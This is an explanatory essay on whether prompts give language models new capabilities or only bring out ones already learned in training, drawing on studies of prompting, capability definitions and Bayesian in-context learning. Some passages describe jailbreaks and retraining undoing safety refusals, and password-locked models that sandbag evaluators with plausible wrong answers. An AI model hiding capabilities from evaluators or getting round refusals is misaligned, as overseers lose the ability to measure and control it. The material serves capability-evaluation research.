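# Whether prompts create dangerous AI capabilities or bring out ones already learned in training

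## What training fixes and what a prompt changes

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. After that, people steer it mainly through the prompt, the text they give it. A model that has behaved harmlessly for months can do something dangerous when the prompt changes. Some argue that the capability was already in the weights and the prompt only brought it out, which would mean the danger originated in development. Others argue that a prompt can supply part of a capability, or that a model is dangerous only in combination with particular users, tools and settings.

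The same problem arises with a harmless question. In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested a 100-metre version of the question on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each of several prompts twenty times. The model never recommended driving when given the plain question, or when also told to act as an expert adviser. When Jo added an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, it recommended driving 17 times out of 20, although the instruction contained no facts about cars. Another prompt stated that the user was at home and her car was in the driveway, but prescribed no steps. With that prompt, the model recommended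 driving only 6 times out of 20.

Jo thinks the model already had the capability before the prompt changed, and the instruction made it write down what it had. The model's statement of the task was about the car in all 17 successes and about the person in the 3 failures. But this was a pilot with one model and one question, by an independent researcher whose product uses the same four-step framework. It also had no control for a model that answers correctly only because it favours driving. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) supplies one by asking whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that still recommends driving has a general lean towards driving and has not worked out where the car needs to be. The instruction's effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the later Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100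 times out of 100 when given the instruction alone, but at most 30% of the time when the instruction was part of a longer commercial prompt.

Larger studies find the same kind of failure. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions with an overlooked obstacle of this sort. The best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. When asked again without the misleading framing, the models could often supply the missing knowledge, and the researchers call the failure one of "elicitation, not competence". They kept questions that a test model had already got wrong, so their rates do not apply to everyday use. Some newer models need less help. *EnigmaForge* (2026) compares tasks that state the question with tasks that leave it implicit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved about 80% of each kind, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 22% of the implicit ones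 despite being second best at recovering the facts.

### What each stage of training does

Pretraining comes first and produces most of the model's capabilities. The developer takes a very large body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or parts of words), and has the network assign a probability to every possible next token at each point. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next a little more probable, and repeats this over the whole body of text. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call this self-supervised learning, because the text itself provides the right answers and nobody has to label it. The developer doesn't list the tasks the model should master either. If predicting the text well requires some French, arithmetic or chemistry, the weights come to encode some of it, and the developer may not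 know how much.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, and it changes the weights again. Developers use it to turn a model that predicts arbitrary text into an assistant that follows instructions, first with sample answers and then with human judgements about which of several answers is better. Safety training is fine-tuning that rewards refusals of harmful requests and penalises compliance. A refusal is not enough to tell whether the change to the weights erased what the model would need in order to comply or only made complying less likely.

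### Fixed weights and a changing context

Once training ends, the model is a mathematical function. Xiao and Zhu write it as

o = g_θ(x₀, x₁, …, x_m)

where θ stands for the weights, the x's are the tokens that the model has in front of it, and o is the output, here a probability for each possible next token. The x's make up the context: the prompt, any earlier conversation, and whatever documents or tool results the software has inserted. To write a sentence, the system picks a token from o, appends it to the context and runs the function again. The model's own words therefore become part of its input, which is how a sentence about getting the car to the car wash could change the advice that followed it.

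The weights, θ, were the same for all of Jo's prompts, and only the inputs, x, differed. Both sides accept this, and they agree that prompts don't alter the weights and that the weights produce no output without some context. They disagree about how much of a given output to attribute to the weights and how much to the context.

Repeating a prompt can improve a model's answers even though it adds no information. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models a list of 50 names and asked for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, answered correctly 21.33% of the time. Repeating the whole prompt raised this to 97.33%, while padding it to the same length with full stops did not help. In models of this type, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the network first processes the names without the question. In the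 second copy, it processes them with the question already in the context. The results show that a prompt can change which computation the weights carry out, though the tests date from early 2025 and the gain mostly vanishes when the model reasons step by step before answering.

Researchers call it in-context learning when a model adapts to a task from material in its context, with no change to its weights. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt pairs 2 with 4 and 3 with 9, and the model completes 7 with 49. The example assumes that training never covered squaring. For a real model, someone would have to establish that, which is rarely easy.

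### Four things people call prompting

People use the word "prompting" for at least four different ways of changing the context:

- An instruction describes what to do. Jo's four steps were an instruction.
- Worked examples show the task already done, as the pairs of numbers do.
- Supplied information gives the model facts to use, such as the car in the driveway or a manual pasted into the conversation.
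- Access to tools lets the model run a search or execute code. Strictly this takes more than a prompt, since software around the model has to carry out the action and put the result back into the context.

Arguments about prompting need to distinguish between instructions, reference material and tools. The instruction "Work through it step by step" gives a model almost nothing it could copy into its answer. A pasted manual may contain the answer, and a tool can do a calculation that the model would get wrong on its own.

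*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) treats both instructions and examples as evidence about a hidden task and calculates how many examples a description of the task is worth. In its simple statistical test case, the task is a set of d unknown numbers that turn inputs into outputs. Each example is one noisy input and output, and a description is a guess at the numbers with precision c (the higher c is, the closer the true numbers lie to the guess). For an ideal predictor that knows almost nothing else, a reliable description leaves an error of d/c, while t examples leave an error of d/(t − d − 1). The two errors are equal when t = c + d + 1, so with d = 5 and c = 100 the description is worth about 106 examples. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the description concerns the wrong task, it is worth only about 4.7 examples, and making it more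 specific hardly helps until some examples show whether it applies.

The ideal predictor in this calculation can already perform every task in the family and only has to determine which one it has been given. The calculation therefore measures how well a prompt identifies a task, not whether a prompt could teach one.

### Learning a task or locating it

The dispute over that point goes back to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights. Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept the weights fixed and specified the task in the prompt, using one of three formats: an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Scores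 generally rose with the number of examples.

Brown and colleagues' best evidence that GPT-3 learns from the prompt came from artificial puzzles. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word after someone had inserted a random punctuation mark or space between its letters. It succeeded 8.26% of the time with only an instruction, 45.4% with one example and 67.2% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues concluded that the model does appear to learn such tasks from the prompt, because it could barely do them without examples and the puzzles were unlikely to occur in the training text. They could not rule out that the puzzles had occurred there. But GPT-3 stayed below 1% on spelling words backwards, however many examples it had.

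Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, interpreted the rising scores differently. They pointed out that a few dozen sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French, so examples that improve a translation must help in some other way. They proposed that the examples indicate which of the many tasks already in the weights the model should carry out, which they called "task location". If so, a better-worded prompt with no examples should work as well. They tried the prompt "French: [sentence] English:". The table shows the larger of their two models' BLEU scores, which measure how closely a machine translation matches a human one.

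| French to English, larger model | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, as published | 22.4 | 31.4 | – | 38.3 |
| Same prompts, rerun by Reynolds and McDonell | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 | – |
| Colon prompt | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 | – |

With the colon prompt, ten examples added a tenth of a point, and a single example lowered the score, apparently because the model treated it as the start of a story. Reynolds and McDonell also noticed that in many of the original zero-shot failures, the model had continued in French or printed a row of underscores instead of attempting a translation. A score that counts such outputs as poor translations understates what the model can do.

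This is good evidence about translation, though it has limits even there. The 64-example prompt still has the highest score in the table, and Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun it. They expected the gap to shrink or disappear with non-attempts removed from the scores, but they did not test this. On the smaller model, the colon prompt without examples scored slightly below the ten-example rerun, though another of their prompts without examples scored above that rerun.

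The choice of task also limits how far the result generalises. Brown and colleagues had written that translation must come from pretraining, and that tasks probably lie on a spectrum from recognising something familiar to learning a skill from scratch. They placed the word puzzles near the learning end, so a French test has no bearing on them. The rise from 8% to 67% may have happened because GPT-3 picked up the procedure from the examples, or because it already had the procedure but was poor at recognising it from an instruction. Later researchers have tended to allow for both possibilities. According to *Beyond Prediction* (2026), work from 2023 found that models can recognise a task from examples even when the answers in them are wrong, and can separately learn pairings of inputs and answers that pretraining did not provide.

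### Capability, propensity and danger

A capability is something a model can do reliably under suitable conditions, whether or not it usually does. An example is writing a working attack on a piece of software from a description of its flaw. A propensity is how likely a model is to do something in a given situation. A model could be able to write that attack and still refuse nineteen out of twenty requests for it.

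A capability is dangerous when someone, or the model itself, could use it to cause serious harm. The standard examples are breaking into computer systems and helping someone make a biological weapon. Neither skill is always harmful. People who repair software, for example, also need to find its flaws. In a section on misuse, Brown and colleagues treat risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, and note that misuse often means using a model in a setting or for a purpose that its makers did not intend.

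The risk from a model depends on more than its capabilities. In "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", people could tell short news articles by GPT-3 from human ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the model could clearly write convincing false news. Yet when the researchers monitored forums where people discuss disinformation and fraud, they found talk of misusing language models, little experimentation and no successful use. They judged that the threat from these people was not immediate. Separating what training put in the weights from what the prompt added would explain where the capability came from, but the risk also depends on factors such as who has the model, what they want, what tools it can reach and who is checking. Those factors would still need to be assessed even if the capability came entirely from the weights.

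## What it means for a model to have a capability it does not show

If a capability is something a model can do reliably under suitable conditions, whether a model has one depends on which conditions count as suitable. A model that fails with every prompt tried so far may lack the skill, or nobody may have found the right prompt yet. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) uses the philosophy of human abilities to separate these possibilities.

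Their running example is Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To test him, someone has to choose the vases and decide what counts as a right answer. Even then, Kevin may have the skill and still do badly because the room is dark or he is distracted. Cognitive scientists call the underlying skill competence and the behaviour on a particular occasion performance. Poor performance can have many causes besides a lack of competence.

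The lighting in Kevin's room is a background condition of the test. For a language model, the background conditions include the way the software splits text into tokens, the rule for picking the next token, and the prompt. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a query, such as the pair 23 and 34, from the input, the text the model receives. A prompting strategy is any procedure that turns queries into inputs. One strategy would turn this pair into "What is 23 + 34?", and another would put several solved sums before that question. A model that fails with one strategy may succeed with another. Harding and Sharadin therefore think a fair comparison of two models may need a different prompt for each, since the same wording can suit one model better than the other.

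### The orthodox analysis

A single success or failure is weak evidence of whether a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce any correct answer by chance, but it would be odd to say it can do sums or write poems. A wrong answer to one test item may come from ambiguous wording or from software that misread the reply, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar items.

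What Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis combines competence and reliability. On this view, a model is able to do something if and only if, in some set of background conditions, it does that thing reliably across queries. They suggest that most people who work on machine learning assume something like this. The analysis correctly implies that Kevin keeps his ability in the dark, because he succeeds in other conditions.

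Harding and Sharadin object that a model can also give right answers by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model has not added the numbers. The same is true of a model that is told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to pick 57, or of UNIFORM if it gets extraordinarily lucky.

These examples don't refute the orthodox analysis, which requires reliable success over many queries. If the user changes 34 to 35, the answer 57 is wrong. But Harding and Sharadin allow any function from queries to inputs as a prompting strategy, which makes a stronger example possible. The strategy could add the two numbers itself and then tell the model to output the total. The model would then be right every time, so on the orthodox analysis it can add, even though it only copies the total.

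Coincidental success is also a practical problem. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early Google language model. BERT scored well at judging whether a conclusion follows from premises, but it relied largely on rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, so a high score on that set is poor evidence that it can reason about causes.

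### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin base their own account on an old idea about people, that they can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. To avoid assuming that a language model tries in the way a person does, they count an output as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task is the best explanation of the output. Under their "conditional analysis of model abilities", a model can do something if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which its attempts succeed reliably across queries.

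To test whether an output is an attempt at a task, they propose changing the input. The output should change if, and only if, the change matters to the task. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "what is 23 + 34?" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". A model told to output 57 fails the first check, and a model picking random numbers fails the second. A model whose totals were always one too low would pass both, so its outputs would count as attempts to add even though it couldn't add correctly.

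An evaluator then discards the outputs that are not attempts, so that refusals don't count as failures, and counts how often the rest succeed under several sets of conditions. If a model refuses nineteen of twenty requests for a software attack and writes a working one the other time, all of its attempts have succeeded. But it has made only one attempt, and Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on results from a narrow range of attempts.

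The test has acknowledged limits. It cannot separate two skills that always produce the same behaviour. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there is nothing to hold constant. In such cases, researchers may need to look inside the network to find out what it is computing.

### A skill that only an elaborate prompt reveals

Under the conditional analysis, a skill that appears only with a particular prompt counts as an ability, however long or strange the prompt is, provided that the prompt works across many queries and the outputs are real attempts. Jo's four-step instruction for the car wash question doesn't yet meet this standard, because Jo tested only that one question. Meeting it would require showing that the model changes its advice when the errand changes, for instance when the user only wants to buy a gift card, but not when only the wording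 changes.

The conditional analysis excludes prompts that supply the answer, but it doesn't exclude prompts that explain how to do the task, which are a harder case. Suppose a prompt gives the complete rules for adding numbers in an invented notation, and a model follows them correctly. Its answers depend on the numbers and not on how the question is phrased, so it passes the test and counts as able to add in that notation, even though it could not have done so without the rules.

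The difficulty comes from treating every prompt like the lighting in Kevin's room, when some are more like a guide to Ming glazes. Better light teaches Kevin nothing about vases, but the guide might. If he can spot forgeries only with the guide open, most people would say that he can spot them with the guide, and would want to know what it contains before saying more.

If having a capability means that some prompt exists with which the model succeeds, then no prompt can give a model a capability it lacked, because the successful prompt was always possible. This would follow from the definition of "capability" alone, whatever the weights contained before anyone wrote the prompt.

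### What "dormant" can mean

Philosophers use the word "disposition" for a property that something can have without always showing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces dispositions with fragility, the disposition to break when struck. A glass can be fragile for years without breaking. If someone packs it in foam and drops it, the foam masks its fragility, so the glass survives even though it is still fragile.

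A similar distinction applies to abilities. A pianist on a train with no piano has the general ability to play but not the specific ability to play now. Someone can also have a specific ability without the general one. Harding and Sharadin imagine that Kevin works for an auctioneer who only shows him vases Kevin has memorised. He can detect forgeries in that job, but he could not detect an unfamiliar one.

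People call a model's capability dormant in at least three situations. In the simplest, nobody has used a prompt that brings it out. This was partly true of GPT-3's French translation, which Reynolds and McDonell improved sharply with a better-worded prompt.

In other cases, safety training has suppressed the capability, so the model seldom attempts the task. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training usually leaves the capability in place. It changes the weights little compared with earlier training, the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs, and a small amount of further training undoes it. Users can also get round it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat refusals. On their account, the training makes the model try less often but hardly changes its chance of success when it does try.

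The comparison with foam is imperfect because foam leaves the glass unchanged, while safety training alters the weights. Researchers have to check case by case whether the training has also damaged the skill. Harding and Sharadin consider a model trained so effectively that no prompt would make it attempt the task. They would want to say that the model had lost the ability, but their analysis may imply otherwise, since it could still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. One repair would be to count a model as capable only if it has a practically available route to the task. They measure availability by the probability the model assigns to outputs that count as taking that route, so availability is a matter of degree.

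Finally, a capability may be locked behind a trigger, so that it appears only when the context contains a particular cue. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) deliberately built models that reveal a hidden capability when given a password. A refusal suggests that the model may have the capability, but a locked model might instead give plausible wrong answers, which an evaluator would record as failed attempts. On the conditional analysis, the model has the ability because it succeeds when given the password, even though an evaluator who doesn't know the password would conclude that the model lacks it.

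All three differ from a capability that the model lacks but could acquire. Someone who has never studied French may be able to learn it, but she can't speak it. A developer may be able to train a skill into a model that did not have it. If being trainable counted as having the skill, a network with random weights would have every capability that training could give it. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a second model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the first. They add that if very little training was enough, the original probably had the ability.

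| Case | Why the skill doesn't appear | What would make it appear |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked for | Nobody has used a suitable prompt | A clear request, or better wording |
| Suppressed by training | The model rarely attempts the task | A prompt that gets round the refusals, or a little retraining |
| Locked behind a trigger | The context lacks the cue | The cue |
| Absent but acquirable | The weights lack something the task needs | Enough training on the task |
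| Absent and out of reach | The network is too small or otherwise unsuited to the task | A different network |

An evaluator who sees only failures often can't tell which row applies. Nobody can try every prompt, so any claim that a capability is absent rests partly on a search that found nothing.

### What counts as the model

A company that sells access to a chatbot may run every answer through a content filter, a separate program that blocks harmful text. Harding and Sharadin suppose that the filter works perfectly. In that case, the weights have the general ability to produce the harmful text, but the system made up of the weights and the filter does not. The filter is more like the foam around the glass than safety training is, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone who obtained a copy of the weights could run them without the filter.

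The answer to "Can this model do it?" therefore depends on what "this model" refers to. Harding and Sharadin use the term for the mathematical function that the weights define, written g_θ earlier, and treat everything else as background conditions. They regard this choice as largely a matter of convention, and their rule of thumb is that anything evaluators hold fixed in every test may as well count as part of the model. A customer using a chatbot through a website can vary only their own text, because the filter and the company's hidden instructions are fixed, while someone who has the weights can change almost everything.

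Tools raise the opposite problem to filters, because they add to what the weights can do. Suppose a model is bad at multiplying long numbers but can send them to a calculator. The model and the calculator together can multiply, while the model's own capability is to recognise a multiplication problem and pass it on correctly. If we treated the calculator as a background condition, like the lighting, we would credit the weights with its arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin propose treating sufficiently complex scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools or memory, as creating a new model, but they don't say how complex it has to be. Since scores can change a great deal with the scaffolding, a claim about a capability is incomplete unless it specifies which parts of the system the evaluators tested.

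What a person can do with a model is a separate question from what the model can do. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software using a model that could not create it on its own. They leave that question to another paper.

### Latent and absent capabilities in *The Master Key Hypothesis*

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, offer a definition meant for experiments. A capability is present in a model M when

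E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

where m is the model's score on query q with prompt p, E is the average over a range of queries and prompts, and τ is a baseline. They also require that the average be well above the baseline and that small changes of wording make little difference. They call a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if only training can supply it. Steering means adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's internal activity while it runs, which changes neither the weights nor the prompt.

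This definition averages over prompts, whereas Harding and Sharadin's uses the best one. Suppose a model scores 90% with one prompt in a hundred and zero with the others. Harding and Sharadin would say it has the ability, if 90% is reliable enough. Its average score is 0.9%, so Balasubramanian and colleagues would not call the capability present, though they could still call it latent. The average also depends heavily on which prompts are included. One of their test models, Qwen1.5-7B, solved 9.2% of a set of school maths problems when asked for the answer alone and 64.4% when asked to reason step by step. An equal mix of the two prompts gives 36.8%.

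The researchers tried to bring out the same skill in models of different sizes. The larger of two Gemma 2 models from Google, with nine billion weights, went from 3.0% to 66.6% on the maths problems with the step-by-step prompt. It reached 60.1% without that prompt when the researchers steered it with a direction taken from the smaller model. The smaller model, with two billion weights, started at 5.8% and reached only 13.3% with the prompt and 9.5% with steering. The researchers conclude that steering, like prompting, can bring out a capability that is "present but dormant" but cannot introduce one that is absent. However, much of their evidence that the smaller model lacked the capability is that prompting and steering failed to bring it out, so the comparison is consistent with their conclusion but does not test it independently.

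A second set of results makes it harder to distinguish latent capabilities from absent ones. On one maths test, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 61.1% with a step-by-step prompt. With steering as well, it scored 71.3%, more than the 67.8% of the version its developer had trained further. An evaluator who used only prompts would have missed this extra performance. Balasubramanian and colleagues admit that their definitions are "functionally incomplete", and suggest that it may matter more how cleanly researchers can isolate a capability inside the network. The steering direction came from comparing a smaller model before and after further training, so it may have brought in some of what that training had produced. Calling the capability "latent" therefore leaves open how much of it was already in the larger model and how much the direction supplied.

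### Presence as a matter of degree

One way to grade a capability is by its chance of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts problems by the probability that a model solves them within a fixed computing budget. For some problems the probability is practically zero, for others it exceeds a threshold that separates reliable success from lucky guesses, and many fall in between. This is useful for describing what a model does under given conditions, but a password-locked model would score near zero without its password, however skilled it was. A second measure has to record how much someone must add to bring out the skill.

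Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure this in bits. They ask for the shortest computer program that reaches a target score δ on a task T, first without any model and then with access to the weights θ. The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

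Here C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that works without the model, and C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that can use the model. The second program may contain a prompt, examples for fine-tuning or a set of changes to the weights, all of which count towards its length. If a skill appears only when someone pastes in a long manual, the manual's length counts towards C(T_δ | θ), unless a shorter program would also work.

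This measure also handles the prompt that did the addition and told the model to repeat the total. A one-line program can add two numbers without a model, so C(T_δ) is tiny. The model's credit, I, can't be larger than C(T_δ), so the model gets almost none. But a model that really can add also gets almost none. The measure is therefore informative only for tasks that are hard to program from scratch, which are the ones Vergara-Browne and colleagues have in mind.

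Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models with 3 to 32 billion weights on maths problems, translation and following instructions. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong results on some of the tasks. The researchers also compared two of the models at different stages of training. After pretraining alone, strong results were already possible, but the programs that got the best results were typically megabytes or gigabytes long. After further training by the developer, far shorter programs reached the same level. Saying only that the capability was present at both stages would be misleading, because it would leave out this difference in program length. The researchers see no principled point at which to draw a line, so they report the whole trade-off between program length and score.

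Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use a related measure to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out a capability from fine-tuning that teaches one. They record how badly the model predicts each new training answer before it learns from it, measured in bits, and add these up. They then subtract what the same number of fresh examples would cost the finished model:

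EDL = Σ ℓ_i − n · L_test

The excess description length (EDL) is the amount of generally useful information the model has learned. Suppose that encoding four training answers takes 6, 2, 1 and 1 bits during training, and encoding each new answer with the finished model takes 1 bit. The training answers take 10 bits in total and four new answers would take 4, so the EDL is 10 − 4 = 6 bits. If the training answers are random, the model has nothing general to learn, so the expected EDL is zero.

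A model that already has a capability may need only information about which of its skills a task calls for. Donoway and colleagues note that someone who asks "What is 2 + 2?" could want "4" or "a simple addition problem", and that one example may show which. *Bits That Count* (2026) measured how much information real models needed and found that bringing out a capability took orders of magnitude less than teaching one to a similar level. Sometimes a few bits in a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

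These measurements are not fully objective. The EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model. It can also fail to separate learning a skill from learning the evaluator's answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so researchers can only find a program that works and conclude that the shortest is no longer than that. Finding a short program therefore shows that little information is needed to bring out the capability. If researchers don't find one, the capability may be absent or the search may have been poor.

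The amount of information needed to unlock a capability is also different from the effort needed to find that information. A random twelve-character password takes up at most 96 bits, at eight bits per character, so a locked model needs very little added information, but guessing the password could still be hopeless. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program and leave out the work of finding it. Harding and Sharadin suggest a measure closer to effort, the amount of computing needed to bring out a capability by fine-tuning. Both information and effort matter for a dangerous capability, because the first person to discover a jailbreak may have to search for months, but anyone who reads it afterwards can copy it in seconds.

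The presence of a capability can be a matter of degree, but a single number is a poor measure of it because a model can be very skilled at something and still be hard to get to do it. Kevin is no worse at spotting forgeries when he works in the dark, and a locked model may be an expert however long its password is. Evaluators can instead report the score a system can reach separately from the resources needed to reach it. A yes-or-no answer then requires a decision about what score is high enough and what resources are low enough. Harding and Sharadin point out that for some harmful capabilities, even one situation in which the model succeeds may be a concern, which would call for a lower standard of reliability than usual. The relevant limit on resources also depends on who is trying. A casual user with a chat window has far fewer resources than a well-funded group that has the weights,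 so the same capability may be out of reach for the user and readily available to the group.

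## The argument that a prompt only brings out what is already in the weights

According to the elicitation claim, prompts only bring out capabilities that are already in the weights. The argument that uses this claim to place the risk in development runs roughly as follows:

1. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged.
2. The model's output depends only on its weights and its context.
3. So whatever a model does when given a prompt, its weights already disposed it to do when given that prompt.
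4. So the capability came from development, and the prompt only revealed it.
5. So the risk came from development too.

Both sides accept the first two statements, but the weights and the context determine only the probability of each token, not the exact words, because the system usually picks tokens at random. The third statement then follows, with "disposed" used in the same sense as for the fragile glass.

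The disputed step in the argument is the one from a model's dispositions to how its capabilities developed. Theories of how prompts work and experiments on small networks with fully known training data both bear on that step. Neither can test the last step, from capability to risk, which also requires premises about users, tools and safeguards.

### A trivial reading and a substantive one

A Python interpreter, the program that runs code written in the Python language, doesn't change when someone uses it. Its output depends only on the interpreter and the script, so it was always disposed to attack another computer when given a script that does so. But the person who wrote the script made the attack, not the interpreter's developers.

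The claim that a prompt only brings out what is already in the weights can be true in a trivial sense. Every output is a function of the weights and the context, so no experiment could show otherwise. In this sense, the claim holds even when the prompt gives the total of a sum and the model only repeats that total.

On the substantive reading, training gave the model a range of behaviours, and a prompt can only select among them, just as a jukebox button can only play a record already in the machine. This claim would be false of a model that learned a task from its prompt when nothing in its training had prepared it for that task.

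The conclusion that the capability came from development depends on the substantive reading. Fixed weights are not enough to support it, because an interpreter also stays fixed while it runs different scripts. Someone who makes the argument has to show that a prompt to a language model works more like a jukebox button, which selects a stored song, than like a script, which gives an interpreter new instructions.

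### Selecting a task by Bayesian inference

One theory of how a prompt could select a behaviour treats the selection as Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising probabilities based on evidence. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to explain in-context learning this way, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021).

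Xie and colleagues start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one kind of text. A short Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer from the opening sentences what kind of document it is. They call this hidden property of a document its concept.

A prompt can set off the same inference. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability as the continuation of "Marie Curie was". Neither example contains anything about Curie. On Xie and colleagues' account, the examples made it probable that the text was pairing names with nationalities, and the weights supplied the rest. For a list of separate concepts, their formula is

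p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over every concept in the training data. The first factor is the prediction that would be right if the text had that concept. The second is the probability of the concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to how common the concept was in training, multiplied by how likely the concept was to produce that prompt. As examples accumulate, the concept that fits them best comes to dominate the sum.

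Prompts, however, don't read like ordinary training text. A real biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a list of examples in a prompt might. Xie and colleagues proved that an idealised model, one that has learned its training distribution perfectly, still makes the best possible predictions once it has enough examples, provided each example gives more evidence about the concept than the jumps obscure. The proof also assumes that the prompt's concept was among those in training. It therefore explains how a prompt could select a concept the model has already learned, but it can't show that prompts do nothing else.

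They tested that assumption separately. They generated 1,000 documents, about ten million tokens, from five artificial concepts and trained small networks on them. Accuracy generally rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Then they gave a four-layer network prompts based on five concepts that were not in its training data, and it failed.

This is more direct evidence than anyone could get from GPT-3, because the researchers knew everything in the training data. But the network was weak, reaching only about 60% accuracy on familiar concepts even with 64 examples. The new concepts were also random, while real tasks often have parts in common. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could handle some unseen concepts if it had learned general operations, such as copying and reordering, that work on new material.

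### Which tasks a prompt can select

The most general treatment of what prompts can select comes from Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They consider a predictor whose training repeatedly draws a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and rewards accurate prediction of each next token. A task here is any process that generates sequences. If the network is flexible enough and training fully succeeds, its predictions approach those of an ideal mixture:

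ξ(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) = ∫ P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, τ) P(τ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) dτ

Here τ is a task, the x's are tokens, and ξ is the ideal predictor. The formula has the same two factors as Xie and colleagues', with an integral in place of the sum because tasks can vary continuously. A prompt goes in front of the sequence as extra evidence, and it changes the predictions by making some tasks more probable and others less. It can't change how common each task was in training, or what each task implies about the next token after a given text.

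Genewein and colleagues ask when a prompt can make this predictor optimal for a target, meaning that it predicts as well as if it had known the target from the start. Such a prompt exists if

P_target(τ) = δ(τ = τ*) and P_train(τ*) > 0

The δ means the target is a single task, τ*, and the second part means training gave that task a nonzero probability. A long enough prompt of ordinary tokens then makes τ* almost certain.

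When the condition fails, a prompt may not be enough. If the target is a mixture of several tasks, there may be no suitable prompt even though training covered every one of them, because long prompts usually single out one task. A prompt also can't make the ideal predictor behave in a way unlike any task in its training mixture. Bayes' rule multiplies each task's starting probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a task that starts at zero stays at zero. However, Genewein and colleagues also describe predictors with training mixtures so broad that, for any computable behaviour, some prompt would produce it, though perhaps an enormously long one.

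### A predictor of coin flips

Suppose that training consists of sequences of coin flips, and that the coins' chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After k heads in n flips, the probability of a coin with bias θ is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Averaging θ over all coins with these probabilities gives the ideal forecast for the next flip:

probability of heads = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

To make the predictor treat the coin as having a 0.2 chance of heads, someone could prompt it with three tails, which gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.2. But a single head afterwards moves the forecast to 2/6, or 0.33. A prompt with 19 heads in 98 flips also gives 0.2, and a head after that moves it only to 21/101, or 0.208. Only the long prompt comes close to selecting the 0.2 coin, because the short one gives the right forecast for just one flip.

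This works even if no coin with a bias of exactly 0.2 appeared in training, provided that training covered the range around it. "Learned in training" therefore has to include tasks that lie between the training examples.

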